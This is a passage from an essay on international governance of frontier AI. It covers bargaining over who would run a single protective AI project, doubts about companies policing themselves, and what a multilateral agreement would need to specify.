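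The coin toss is hard to imagine in AI. Countries would be glad to let somebody else pay for asteroid defence, but many would want to run the protective AI project themselves, because whoever ran it would also control the most powerful technology in the world. So they would bargain over who gets to run it. Asteroid defence has a milder version of this problem, since a country that can push an asteroid away from Earth might also learn to push one towards it.

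The companies are poor judges of which project deserves this trust. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown. Other critics cited in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead. In its November statement, OpenAI credits competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power. Concentration of power is also the main objection to a single Western project.

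Governments could choose the project instead, but each would probably favour one it could control. For the others to accept the choice, an agreement would have to specify what the project may do to dangerous systems elsewhere, who can order it to stop, and how its benefits will reach countries that gave up their own projects. It would also have to protect the project from sabotage by states that did not trust these promises. Such an agreement would need nearly as many willing participants as one under the weakest-link rule, even though only one participant would be building anything.
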